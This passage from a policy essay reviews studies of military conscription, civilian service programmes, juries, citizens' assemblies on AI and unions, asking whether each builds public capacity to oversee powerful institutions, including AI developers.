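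Six months later, the two groups no longer differed. According to ScienceNordic's *Researchers conducted a gender equality experiment on 500 recruits*, the men had returned to the attitudes they held on their first day. The army sorts soldiers into new units after basic training, so many of the men had probably lost the daily contact that changed their minds. The improved views of immigrants may have faded in the same way.

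The Spanish effects lasted far longer. One likely reason is that Spanish men served for longer, between 9 and 24 months. Another is that men learn about women from many sources besides eight weeks with female colleagues, whereas a year in Andalusia may be most of a Basque's first-hand experience of the region. The Spanish effects may have faded too. Nobody surveyed the men when they left the barracks, so the slight warmth they still felt towards their host region could be what remained of a much stronger feeling.

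### Turkish conscripts in a civil conflict

Random postings can also do harm, as in Turkey, where a "base lottery" decides where conscripts serve after basic training. In 1984 the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began an armed campaign for an independent Kurdish state, concentrated in the southeast. From then until 2011, the lottery sent about a quarter of conscripts, nearly 3.5 million men, to bases in the conflict area.

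*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* (Kibris and Cesur, 2022) analysed a 2019 survey of 5,024 former conscripts who lived far from the fighting, comparing them by how intense the conflict was when and where they served. Serving amid intense conflict raised an index of animosity by 0.3 standard deviations. These men were more opposed to a negotiated peace, less willing to have minority neighbours, and more in favour of a ruler who would use the harshest measures to restore order. They had also moved to the political right by a similar amount, and these effects largely persisted for years after service.

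Kibris and Cesur found no convincing gain in civic participation among Turkish conscripts, measured by voting, party membership and membership of associations. Several earlier studies had suggested that war makes people more active in public life, but those studies mostly examined people who still lived in damaged communities and needed one another to rebuild them. The conscripts went home to peaceful towns, where they had no such need.

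Kibris and Gerling (2022), in *Armed conflict exposure and trust*, used the same survey and found that serving in a conflict environment raised both social and institutional trust, while personally experiencing violence there lowered both. They suggest that men who came through unharmed felt the world was kinder than they had feared, and that men who saw violence concluded the opposite. The finding about violence is less secure, because the lottery decided where a man served but not whether he experienced violence there.

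The two Turkish papers suggest that the same postings could increase both trust in people generally and hostility towards minorities. This is a serious problem with using social trust as a sign of healthy oversight. Researchers who asked only whether most people can be trusted might find an improvement, even as former soldiers became more willing to accept a ruler nobody could restrain.

The Turkish case does not disprove the value of contact. The army posted all conscripts outside their home province, so men with quiet postings also left home and met strangers. The postings differed in whether there was fighting. Men sent to the southeast saw a part of the country they might never have visited, much as some Spaniards did when posted to Catalonia, but they saw it while fighting was going on there.

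### What the successful postings share

The Spanish and Nigerian postings took people to places they would probably not have gone otherwise. About half of the Spanish men who served outside their home region would never have lived outside it without the posting. The men whose identity changed, those from the nationalist regions, also reported a larger increase in exposure to people from other regions (0.69 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for other men). But they had felt least Spanish to begin with and so had more room to change, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Either way, moving people through a service programme would probably have the most effect on those who have met few outsiders, and little effect on those who already live and work among them.

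Attitudes towards other people improved where recruits lived and worked together as equals. The Norwegian roommates lived and worked this way, and most of the Spanish conscripts shared large barracks. Nigerian graduates went as outsiders to communities that already had their own ties. They learned a lot about the country, but their feelings about other groups did not improve. This explanation is only plausible because there are so few countries to compare, but it agrees with the experiments in which contact worked best when people depended on one another.

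Contact did not clearly change opinions about policy in any of the peaceful cases. Spaniards thought slightly better of the region where they had served, and Norwegians thought better of immigrants as workers, but their views on redistribution and welfare rights stayed much the same. Postings clearly shifted views on how to run the country only in Turkey, where views moved against negotiation and restraint.

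These studies also provide little evidence about class, the division that mass job loss might widen most. The Nigerian participants were all graduates, and the Norwegian army selects recruits partly on school grades. Spanish men who served elsewhere remembered their comrades as more socially mixed, but only by 0.17 standard deviations, and the study did not test whether this changed their views of richer or poorer people.

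If contact produced most of the Spanish gains, programmes outside the army could provide it too. Bagues and Roth suggest helping students to study in other regions, and Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues mention educational exchanges and civilian service. Such programmes would avoid the risks of military life. But voluntary exchanges tend to attract people who are already curious about the rest of the country, while the Spanish lottery also reached men who would otherwise have stayed at home.

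## Does civilian service build civic capacity?

Civilian service seems to do little for trust or political activity, though it may give people lasting confidence in their ability to organise. The best evidence comes from an American trial that offered places in a youth corps at random. Eighteen months later, the people offered places were no more trusting, did no more volunteering and felt no better able to influence local government than those turned away. Less rigorous research on AmeriCorps, the US government's main civilian service programme, found better results for confidence but not for voting. Nearly all civilian programmes take volunteers, so most studies are open to selection bias.

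### Two trials of youth corps

American youth corps descend from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave unemployed young men work in camps during the Great Depression. Charities and public agencies run today's corps. Members, mostly under 25, repair parks, tutor children or help after disasters. They usually earn the minimum wage or less, and many corps also offer classes and job training. When researchers planned the larger of the two trials, more than half of new members had no high school diploma.

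In the first trial, reported in *Impacts of Service*, Jastrzab, Masker and colleagues (1996) randomly chose which applicants could enter four large corps. About 15 months later, they compared members with the control group on 41 outcomes covering education, work, and personal and social responsibility, and found significant differences on only four. Members were more likely to have worked for pay and had worked more hours, partly because time in the corps counted as work. Fewer members had been arrested (12%, against 17% of the control group), but fewer had earned a technical certificate. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 41 tests, so four is not many. The corps' benefits exceeded their costs by $1.04 an hour, mainly through the work itself, which is a reason to run them that is unrelated to civic capacity.

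The second trial, *National Evaluation of Youth Corps* (Price, Williams and colleagues, 2011), was larger and included many more questions about civic life. The researchers recruited 21 corps and randomly divided 2,043 applicants, letting 1,357 join and keeping the other 686 out of any corps for 18 months. About three-quarters of the applicants answered a survey at the end of that period. Among those offered a place, 46.3% had volunteered through an organisation in the past year, not counting their corps work, compared with 47.9% of the control group. The trial would probably have detected a gain of 10 percentage points in volunteering but could easily have missed one of 4 or 5.

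The table gives the main estimates for attitudes and political activity. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals that follow from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Effect of being offered a place (SD) | Plausible range (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | −0.10 | −0.22 to +0.02 |
| Engagement in politics | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
| Sense of neighbourhood and civic obligation | −0.07 | −0.17 to +0.03 |
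| Confidence in working with local government | +0.04 | −0.09 to +0.17 |
| Confidence in starting a community effort | +0.05 | −0.08 to +0.18 |
| Appreciation of diversity | +0.04 | −0.08 to +0.16 |

The measure of social trust also includes trust in the local police, but the range allows for at most a very small gain. Besides volunteering, Price and colleagues tested 21 civic and life-skills outcomes. Only the fall in political engagement, which covers things like talking to others about politics, was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21, so they concluded that the corps had no effect in this area. Some members may also have avoided politics because AmeriCorps, which supported about half of corps members, bars political activity during service.

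About 15% of the people offered a place never enrolled, so the estimated effects on those who did are nearly a fifth larger than the ones in the table, which makes little difference to the conclusions. The corps did not clearly help any particular group. African American men had benefited most in the 1996 trial, including on measures of social responsibility, but showed no special benefit in this one. Applicants who had joined for civic reasons showed none either. None of the 21 corps significantly raised volunteering, and one lowered it.

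Nine in ten members were satisfied with the experience and 83% would enrol again, even though their civic attitudes had not measurably improved. High satisfaction, which programmes often publish as a sign of success, is therefore not enough to show that service improves civic attitudes.

About 30% of the control group enrolled in education or training during the 18 months, and another 61% had a job at some point. The trial therefore compared a youth corps mainly with ordinary work and study, in years when most young Americans could still find jobs. If a job builds civic capacity about as well as a corps does, a trial like this would find no difference between them. This would be fairly encouraging for using service to replace lost work, because service would only have to match a job. But the results fit equally well with neither having any effect. To distinguish between these explanations,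 researchers would need to compare corps members with people who have no work at all.

### AmeriCorps members eight years later

The Corporation for National and Community Service's *Still Serving* (2008) has the longest follow-up of any study here. The Corporation ran AmeriCorps, so it was assessing its own programme, though with an outside research firm. The study surveyed people who joined AmeriCorps in 1999 and 2000, most recently in 2007. Most members served in the State and National branch, which places people with local charities and public bodies. The comparison group for this branch was people who had phoned the AmeriCorps information line around the same time but not joined.

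The researchers used each person's background, motives and earlier volunteering to estimate how likely they were to join. They then compared members with non-members who had similar odds, and for most outcomes they measured how much people had changed since 1999. These steps remove much of the selection bias but probably not all of it. Someone who phones for information and then spends a year tutoring on a small allowance may be more determined than someone who only phones, and survey questions measure determination poorly. Only 58% of the people who answered the first survey also answered the last one.

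The table shows estimated effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant results. It covers both branches, including the residential one, the National Civilian Community Corps (NCCC). The earlier figures come from a report the Corporation published in 2004.

| Outcome | State and National, 2004 report | State and National, 2007 | NCCC, 2004 report | NCCC, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
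| Confidence in working with local government | 0.21* | 0.28* | 0.34* | 0.42* |
| Confidence in leading a community effort | 0.33* | 0.25* | 0.21 | 0.53* |
| Activity in community affairs | 0.16* | 0.19* | 0.44* | 0.18 |
| Sense of civic obligation | 0.16* | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Appreciation of diversity | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.39* | 0.19 |
| Volunteering | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16* | 0.28* |
| Voting in a presidential election | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
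| Social trust | not asked | −0.02 | not asked | 0.36* |

State and National members gained mostly in confidence. The differences in the raw answers look modest. Of the members, 41% thought they could definitely get local government to fix a pothole in their street, compared with 38% of the comparison group. For starting an after-school programme with other residents, the figures were 59% and 52%. Members' sense of civic obligation had risen slightly by the first report but then faded.

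Members' behaviour changed less than their confidence. They were somewhat more likely than the comparison group to take part in community meetings and events (69%, against 63%). They were no more likely to work on a campaign, and only those from poor backgrounds were more likely to contact a government official about an issue. In the 2006 congressional elections, members were less likely to vote (73%, against 80%), a statistically significant difference.

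Members were also more likely to go into public service careers, by 0.26 SD. This may help explain why their confidence lasted, since people who work for a city or school district soon learn whom to call. Service could also help oversight without changing anyone's trust, if some former members go on to work for agencies that investigate powerful companies. The study did not measure how many do.

The youth corps trial casts doubt on part of the gain in confidence found in the AmeriCorps research. Price and colleagues modelled some of their measures on that research, including questions about fixing potholes and getting an issue onto a state ballot. The largest effect on corps members' confidence that fits their data reasonably well is about 0.2 SD, below the AmeriCorps estimates of 0.25 and 0.28. The two groups of members do differ, though. Among State and National members, 92% had finished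 high school and 30% already had a degree, so they may have been given more responsibility and learned more from it. Still, the randomised trial found almost no effect and the matched comparison found a gain on similar questions, so selection bias probably explains some of that gain.

### Living in teams

The NCCC resembles military service more closely than the rest of AmeriCorps does. It houses members aged 18 to 24 on regional campuses and sends them out in teams of 10 to 12 on projects that last six to eight weeks. Its comparison group is also better, because it consists of eligible applicants who either turned down a place or missed out because there were too few. The samples are small, though, with 475 members and 401 people in the comparison group at the start.

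NCCC members' appreciation of cultural and ethnic diversity initially fell by 0.39 SD relative to the comparison group. The researchers probably measured this in the last weeks of service, when members had lived together for about ten months. Members may have arrived with high ideals that daily friction wore down, while the comparison group's ideals faced no such test. The teams also offered limited contact between ethnic groups, because 86% of members were white. By 2007 the estimated effect was slightly positive and could have been due to chance. If the researchers had stopped measuring at the end of service, they would have concluded that the NCCC made people less tolerant. Similarly, the Norwegian army researchers would have concluded that mixed squads produced lasting gains if they had not followed up six months later.

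In 2007, 85% of former NCCC members said that other people can be trusted, against 71% of the comparison group. This is the only sign in any of these studies that civilian service builds social trust. The Corporation for National and Community Service suggests that relying on teammates may be the reason. That is plausible, since State and National members did not live in teams and showed no difference in trust. But nobody asked either group about trust in 1999, so the researchers could not measure any change, and the result depends entirely on how well they matched the groups. People who choose to share a dormitory with strangers for a year may well have been more trusting before they joined.

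The estimated effect on NCCC members' confidence in leading a community effort is puzzling for a different reason, because it more than doubled after service ended. People may need several years to find chances to lead, or former members who were doing well may have been easier to trace or more willing to respond eight years later.

### England's National Citizen Service

England's National Citizen Service (NCS), a much shorter programme, offered 16- and 17-year-olds time away from home with teenagers from other backgrounds, along with volunteering and training in life skills. Before the pandemic it lasted two to four weeks. An evaluation of the summer 2019 programme found gains across its measures of life skills. From 2023 the residential part shrank to between two and four nights.

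The results for the shorter version are much less favourable. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Evaluation of National Citizen Service 2023 to 2025* (2026) matched 2,984 residential participants with 2,949 other teenagers from a national register of pupils, and compared how the two groups' answers changed over four to nine months. Participants' scores rose relative to the other group's in leadership (0.20 SD), seeking and giving help (0.16), the importance they attached to mixing with different people (0.13) and problem-solving (0.10). Their relative scores fell in responsibility (−0.21), social inclusion (−0.16), working with new and different people (−0.12) and empathy (−0.08).

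The researchers found no significant effect on the outcomes closest to oversight, which were civic engagement, hours spent volunteering, and answers to a group of questions about the local area. Those questions included whether teenagers trusted people there and felt able to influence local decisions. The survey could reliably detect effects of about 0.10 SD, so it would probably have detected a substantial gain. Participants did report more kinds of volunteering, but that question covered the previous six months, which for many of them included the NCS trip itself.

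The trips lasted only two to four nights, which plausibly explains the null results, and the organisations that ran them also doubted how much they could achieve in that time. But the short stay does not explain the negative results well, because a trip too short to matter should leave teenagers as they were. The evaluators suggest that meeting different people made participants more aware of their own shortcomings, so they rated themselves lower. Some of the wording supports this, since the measure that rose was about how important it is to treat people with respect regardless of their background, and one of those that fell was about whether the teenager does so. Young people who come to care more about respect could judge their own conduct more harshly without behaving any worse.

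Problems with the survey are at least as likely a cause. According to the technical annex from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, about 13,000 participants received an invitation in the first year, and only about 9% answered both surveys. Women made up 69% of those who did, against 43% of participants. Weighting can correct for sex, but not for whatever makes some teenagers more willing to fill in forms. The evaluators also mention exam stress. But in the first year both groups answered the second survey in the same months, so exams should have affected them similarly.

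It would be wrong to accept the improvement in leadership but explain away the decline in responsibility, because both come from the same comparison, and any flaw serious enough to create a false loss could also create a false gain. Participants began below the comparison group on leadership and ended level with it, which could mean that NCS helped them or that they were catching up anyway.

The contrast with 2019 is also hard to interpret. The evaluators think changes to the programme and problems with delivery and data collection explain it better than their changes in method do, but those changes were considerable. The 2019 comparison group had expressed interest in NCS without taking part, while the new one came from the general pupil register. The evaluators also reworded the questions about social cohesion and planned surveys six months apart instead of three. Some of the earlier gains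 might have disappeared by six months even after a longer stay. Nobody has tested long and short versions of NCS against each other, so it is unclear whether restoring the longer programme would restore its effects.

Participants' own impressions were far more positive than the results of the comparison. About 66% said they now felt more positive towards people from different backgrounds, and 62% said NCS had made them more likely to volunteer. The government announced the programme's closure in November 2024, more than a year before it published these results.

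### Before-and-after surveys and alumni figures

Maryland began a state service programme in 2023. Members work for a public body, charity or business with a service mission for about nine and a half months, earn at least $15 an hour and receive $6,000 on completion. *Maryland Corps / Service Year Option Impact Evaluation Report* (Dietz, Spreen and colleagues, 2026) compares former members' jobs and education with those of similar people in a national survey. It has no comparison group for civic outcomes, only members' answers at the start and end of the year.

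Members left service more confident that they could identify problems in their communities. They reported smaller gains in their connection to those communities, their appreciation of diversity and their likelihood of joining civic activities other than elections. More of them had registered to vote, and they thought they were more likely to vote in national elections.

Many of these changes might have happened without the programme. Young people tend to become more involved in public life as they get older, and the two groups of members served on either side of the 2024 presidential election, when campaigns were urging people to register. In the youth corps trial, Price and colleagues found that volunteering rose from 42.8% to 46.3% among applicants offered a place, but rose slightly more in the control group. Without that comparison, the increase would have looked like a modest success.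 Maryland's civic results are compatible with a benefit, but they are very weak evidence of one.

Comparisons of former members with the general public, such as Service Year Alliance's voting figures (91% against 64%), are even weaker evidence. The AmeriCorps study offers a way to check what such a gap means, because it has figures for members, similar people who never joined, and American adults in general.

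| | State and National members | Similar people who did not join | American adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 92% | 92% | 62% |
| Voted in 2004 | 86% | 88% | 58% |
| Voted in 2006 | 73% | 80% | 44% |
| Say other people can be trusted | 70% | 71% | 49% |

In 2004, AmeriCorps members voted at a rate 28 percentage points above the public's, almost the same as the 27-point gap in the Service Year Alliance figures. But people who had only phoned to ask about AmeriCorps voted at a slightly higher rate than those who served. Among NCCC members, 91% voted in that election, compared with 93% of applicants who never joined. A 27-point gap is therefore about what one would expect if a service year had no effect on voting. Service Year Alliance's programmes might still raise turnout, but a comparison with the public cannot show whether they do. A comparison with applicants who narrowly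 missed a place would be much more informative, and any programme with more applicants than places could make one by choosing its members by lottery.

### Service that stays out of politics

AmeriCorps members may not take part in political activity while they serve. The rule is meant to stop a government from using the thousands of young people it pays as campaign workers. The Argentine conscripts who absorbed their rulers' opinions show that this danger is real.

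But the ban also keeps members away from much of what oversight involves. They may spend a year tutoring, building houses or clearing trails, and learn to run a team and deal with a city department, but they get little practice in pressing officials who do not want to answer. Given the ban, the Corporation for National and Community Service itself found it unsurprising that former members were no more politically active than other people. Former members did feel better able to get a pothole fixed or an after-school club started, which fits this explanation because a cooperative local government is usually glad to help with such things.

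A service programme could teach harder skills without favouring a party. Members could learn to read a public budget, request government records or question an official at a hearing, then use those skills on a local problem. Some youth corps may already do this, but Price and colleagues did not record what each corps taught, and none of the other evaluations tested such training separately. Its effect on how people deal with powerful institutions is therefore unknown.

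## Do juries, citizens' assemblies and unions build oversight more directly?

Juries, citizens' assemblies and unions let people use power together, which most service programmes avoid. Deliberating on a jury or in a large American experiment seems to have made some politically inactive people more likely to vote. Whether these institutions also give people power over AI is a separate question. Unions in California won seven of the nine AI bills they wanted in 2026, while assemblies on AI have so far produced recommendations that officials promise only to consider.

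### Jurors who voted more often

American courts summon jurors at random and can penalise people who ignore the summons, so studies of jurors avoid much of the selection bias that affects studies of volunteers. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) tested whether deliberating on a jury makes people more likely to vote. They collected court records on 13,237 jurors in eight counties and found voting histories for 65% of them, typically covering about five years on either side of the trial.

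The study compares jurors who deliberated with jurors whose trial ended early, such as when the two sides settled or the judge declared a mistrial. Both groups had been seated on a jury, and jurors have little influence over whether a case settles. Cases that end early may still differ from other cases, so the comparison is not quite as good as one that assigns jurors to deliberate by lottery.

Among people who had voted in fewer than half of past elections, serving on a criminal jury that reached a verdict raised later turnout by about 4 percentage points. The effect was about 7 points for those on hung juries, which fail to agree on at least one charge. Turnout did not detectably change among people who already voted often or among civil jurors, who decide disputes such as claims for damages.

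Gastil and colleagues think the deliberation itself made the difference. Hung juries deliberated for about nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached a verdict, and the effect grew with the number of charges. Alternates, who hear a trial but don't deliberate, showed no significant change. But their estimated gain of 2 points is too imprecise to distinguish from the 4-point gain for jurors who reached a verdict.

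These results are less certain than they appear because the researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and make statistical significance easier to reach. Under the usual two-sided test, neither the 4-point nor the 7-point effect would be significant, and the contrast between infrequent voters on criminal juries and everyone else could be due to chance.

Similar results in other samples make up for some of this. A second sample, from King County in Washington, also showed a gain of about 4 points among infrequent voters who deliberated. Combining it with the main estimate for verdicts gives a gain of roughly 4 points, plus or minus about 4, so the effect is probably real but may be very small. An earlier pilot, *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002), found a larger effect in Thurston County, but it adds less independent support because that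 county is also one of the eight in the main study.

Juries nearly meet Allport's conditions for contact that reduces prejudice, since jurors have equal votes, share a task and work under a judge's authority. But researchers cannot tell from voting records whether jurors came to think better of people unlike themselves.

Civil juries are the juries most likely to judge an AI company, but they show the least sign of making jurors more active in civic life. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, note that a seven-state study found no overall increase in civic engagement after civil jury service. Civil juries still have power over a company, because it has to pay the damages they award whether or not the jurors vote more afterwards. But they hear only disputes that are brought to court and not settled, and judges usually decide requests for court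 orders, such as California's against OpenAI.

### America in One Room

Like juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies combine random selection with structured discussion. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then usually choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the public in traits such as age, sex and education. Participants read briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps a few people from dominating. A deliberative poll measures how participants' opinions change, while a citizens' assembly works towards joint recommendations.

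The best test of how deliberation affects people is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. In 2019 it brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same surveys without attending. By the end, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans had risen by 13 points and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats by 14, according to *America in One Room*, a summary by the research organisation NORC.

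PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, reports that a year later participants had largely returned to their old views on policy and on the other party, much as Norwegian soldiers returned to their old views on women. But participants who had begun with little interest in politics, or little knowledge of it, were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote, to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and to feel that their opinions were worth hearing. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) also finds significant differences in voting a year later and attributes them to greater political engagement.

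This result is better for oversight than a lasting gain in warmth would have been, since people can vote against a government without liking the other party's supporters. It also matches the jury study, where only the less active voters changed. But the evidence is weaker than evidence from a draft lottery. People had to accept an invitation and give up a weekend, so those who came may have been more likely to change than the control group.

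Scale is a bigger difficulty. Reaching 1% of American adults would take more than 5,000 gatherings of this size. The researchers are looking into online versions, which would cost far less and might use an AI moderator. In discussions about AI, such a moderator would give its developer a way to influence what people say about the developer's own industry.

### Assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

Several bodies have used these methods on AI. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reported in *People Shaping AI* on an online forum about AI agents, held with six companies including Meta and Microsoft. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) covers four days of discussion at EPFL, a Swiss federal university of technology. California asked residents about AI through its Engaged California programme, and Newsroom America summarised the findings in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation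 Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The European Commission convened a panel on democracy that discussed AI among other subjects (*Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, 2026).

| Forum | Who took part | What they wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents mainly for low-risk tasks; privacy safeguards and user approval for medical or financial ones | Companies welcomed the findings but announced no specific changes |
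| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland | A federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Final report records no commitment from any authority |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who signed up | Companies accountable for harm, limits on AI's use of resources, rules on where and how AI may be used | State says the findings will help guide policy |
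| European Citizens' Panel, November 2026 | About 150 people from all 27 EU countries | 23 recommendations, including more transparent political decisions and safer online spaces | Commission says they will inform its work |

The Stanford lab also ran a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. With so few Coloradans, a simple comparison of the state's participants and controls could reliably detect only shifts of about half a standard deviation or more.

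By early December 2026, no authority had clearly changed an AI rule because of any of these forums. The European panel can't fairly be blamed for this, since it finished only on 22 November. The Brussels Times reports in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) that the Commission will use the panel's proposals in its work on the European Democracy Shield. Because that plan already exists, it will be hard to tell whether the panel changed anything.

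California's timing was worse. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the year's bills, but his office did not release the residents' priorities until 13 October, too late to affect those decisions. Officials may have seen early answers before the deadline.

### Small, easily ignored and open to steering

Even a random group of 40 is too small to show what the public thinks. If 60% of its members back a proposal, public support could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Defenders of assemblies would reply that assemblies are meant to find out what people think after studying a question, which no poll of uninformed people can show. That is a good reason to read an assembly's arguments, but not to treat its votes as the nation's.

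The groups are also less representative than a random sample, because many of the people invited can't or don't want to attend. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend. Those 177 were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents, and choosing the final 40 by a weighted draw only partly corrected this. The 40 included very few unemployed people and many regular voters, so there were probably few people at high risk of losing work and few who had the most to gain from civic practice.

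Engaged California began with volunteers rather than a random draw. The state promised live forums with a smaller group that reflected its workforce (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, California Governor's Office, 2026). It planned to choose that group from people who had already signed up, according to *California wants to hear from you on AI* (California's Office of Data and Innovation). Matching volunteers to the workforce by age or occupation cannot make them typical in their interest in AI.

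Organisers can steer an assembly through the question they set, the experts they choose and the options they leave out. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again the next day. One of the assembly's proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Participants also left with a more favourable view of AI, though they still wanted an audit body and a tax on some AI providers.

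None of this shows that EPFL manipulated anyone. A separate association ran the discussions, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But participants are unlikely to notice an argument that nobody presented, so their rating is weak evidence of balance. A control group, or a second assembly with different experts, would test balance better.

In the forum on AI agents, the companies' influence came more through the choice of subject than through the briefing papers. Outside organisations checked those papers for balance, which is a real safeguard. But the guiding questions in Meta's account, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. A participant who wanted to discuss whether companies should release more capable agents at all, or who should inspect them first, would have had to go beyond those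 questions.

Governments can make assemblies harder to ignore by promising in advance to act on their proposals or put them to a vote. In Ireland, assemblies came before the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018. *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, from Irish Legal News, reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has asked for an assembly on AI. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, from the governing party Fine Gael. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent assembly, which could at least ask ministers what they had done with its earlier advice.

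The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) compare the race between companies to a stag hunt, in which hunters all eat well if they cooperate, but each will chase a hare if he expects the others to desert. Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same.

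Landemore and Tang argue that rivals need reassurance more than force. They want independent evaluators to verify what companies are doing, and an assembly independent of companies and governments to act as a witness that every side can believe. The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival that slowed down had a payoff of 12 instead of 4, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no assembly could change that. Landemore and Tang answer that such a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but the United States and China would both have to believe this. They would also have to let evaluators gather the evidence, since randomly chosen citizens cannot inspect a secret data centre.

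### What unions won in California

Unions have more power to insist on what they want. Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that California's unions wanted nine AI bills and told Governor Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, including limits on using AI in patient care and in firing people, and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. A year earlier he had vetoed several AI bills that unions backed.

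The threat was probably not the only reason for the change. AI had become more unpopular, and this year's bills differed from last year's. Still, unlike the residents who took part in Engaged California, the unions had something a politician wanted. But the laws the unions backed mostly restrain employers who use AI, and do little to reveal what developers find when they test new models.

Unions can also limit AI by contract. The agreement that ended the 2023 screenwriters' strike barred studios from making writers use AI and required studios to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. Such terms bind only the companies that sign them and can be lost in each new round of bargaining.

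In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and, on some matters, a veto. Employers need its agreement, or an arbitration ruling, before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. This helps when members lack technical skill, which trust cannot replace. The rights have gaps. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's consent, partly because the employer could not see how they used it.

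*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research on works councils and on employees who sit on company boards. It finds small or near-zero effects on workers and firms, and suggests this is partly because codetermination laws give workers little authority.

### Do unions make members more active and more tolerant?

Unions seem to raise political participation even among people who don't belong to them. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compared neighbouring counties on either side of American state borders and found that turnout was 2 to 3 percentage points lower where a right-to-work law had passed. These laws weaken unions by letting workers avoid paying for the representation they receive. The difference is smaller than the estimated effect of serving on a criminal jury on infrequent voters,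 but it applies to a whole county.

The same laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 points. Unions mobilise voters partly for the party they favour, so a government that wanted more civic activity might still refuse to strengthen them. That partisanship also helps explain why politicians listen to unions.

The evidence on attitudes to other groups is thinner. Frymer and Grumbach found in *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics* (2021) that white Americans who joined a union between 2010 and 2016 became less racially resentful than those who did not. The study followed the same people over time, but people whose views were already changing may have been more likely to take union jobs. Unions have an incentive to reduce racial divisions because employers can exploit them during a strike. Many American unions still excluded Black workers well into the twentieth century,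 so this incentive has not always been enough.

### Bargaining with fewer workers

If employers come to need little human labour, unions lose the leverage of strikes. How fast this happens depends on which workers remain as well as how many. Suppose machines replace 900 of a port's 1,000 dockworkers, but the port still needs the other 100 to keep the cranes running. A strike by those 100 would stop the port as completely as a strike by all 1,000 once did. But if the cranes could run for a month without them, or AI could handle the repairs, the strike would achieve almost nothing.

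Workers in that position may have great power for a while, but they have little reason to use it for the 900 who have gone. Unions that bargain before the jobs disappear can do better. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise in return for protection from layoffs and about $29 million for pensions and guaranteed pay. Those docks now employ far fewer people per ton of cargo, but the union remains powerful.

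Unions' political leverage might outlast their power to strike, because members who lose their jobs keep their votes. But those members usually stop paying dues and no longer meet at work, where unions recruit and organise them. Only about one in ten American employees now belongs to a union. The California victories therefore show what organised workers can do while employers need them, but are weak evidence of what they could do in a largely automated economy.

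### Compared with a year of service

The four institutions have almost opposite strengths. Service offers the deepest contact and has the best studies, while unions and juries offer more power.

| | People reached | Depth of contact | Evidence on civic effects | Power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juries | Random summonses, but courts seat only a fraction of those called | Hours of deliberation | Large comparisons with cancelled trials; small gain in voting for some jurors | Binding, in the few cases that reach them |
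| Assemblies and deliberative polls | Usually dozens or hundreds | Usually a few days | One national experiment with a control group and a one-year follow-up | Advice only, unless a government commits itself |
| Unions and works councils | About one in ten American employees belongs to a union | Years, mostly with colleagues | Comparisons across borders and over time; no lotteries | Contracts, lobbying and some legal vetoes, mainly over employers |
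| National service | Potentially a whole age group | Months, often living together | Lotteries and randomised trials, with few gains in trust | None directly |

A government could combine some of these strengths by calling people to citizens' assemblies as courts call jurors, with pay and a legal duty to attend. That would bring in many of the people who ignored the Swiss letters. If officials drew more names than they needed, researchers could compare the people called with those who were not, as they do with draft lotteries.

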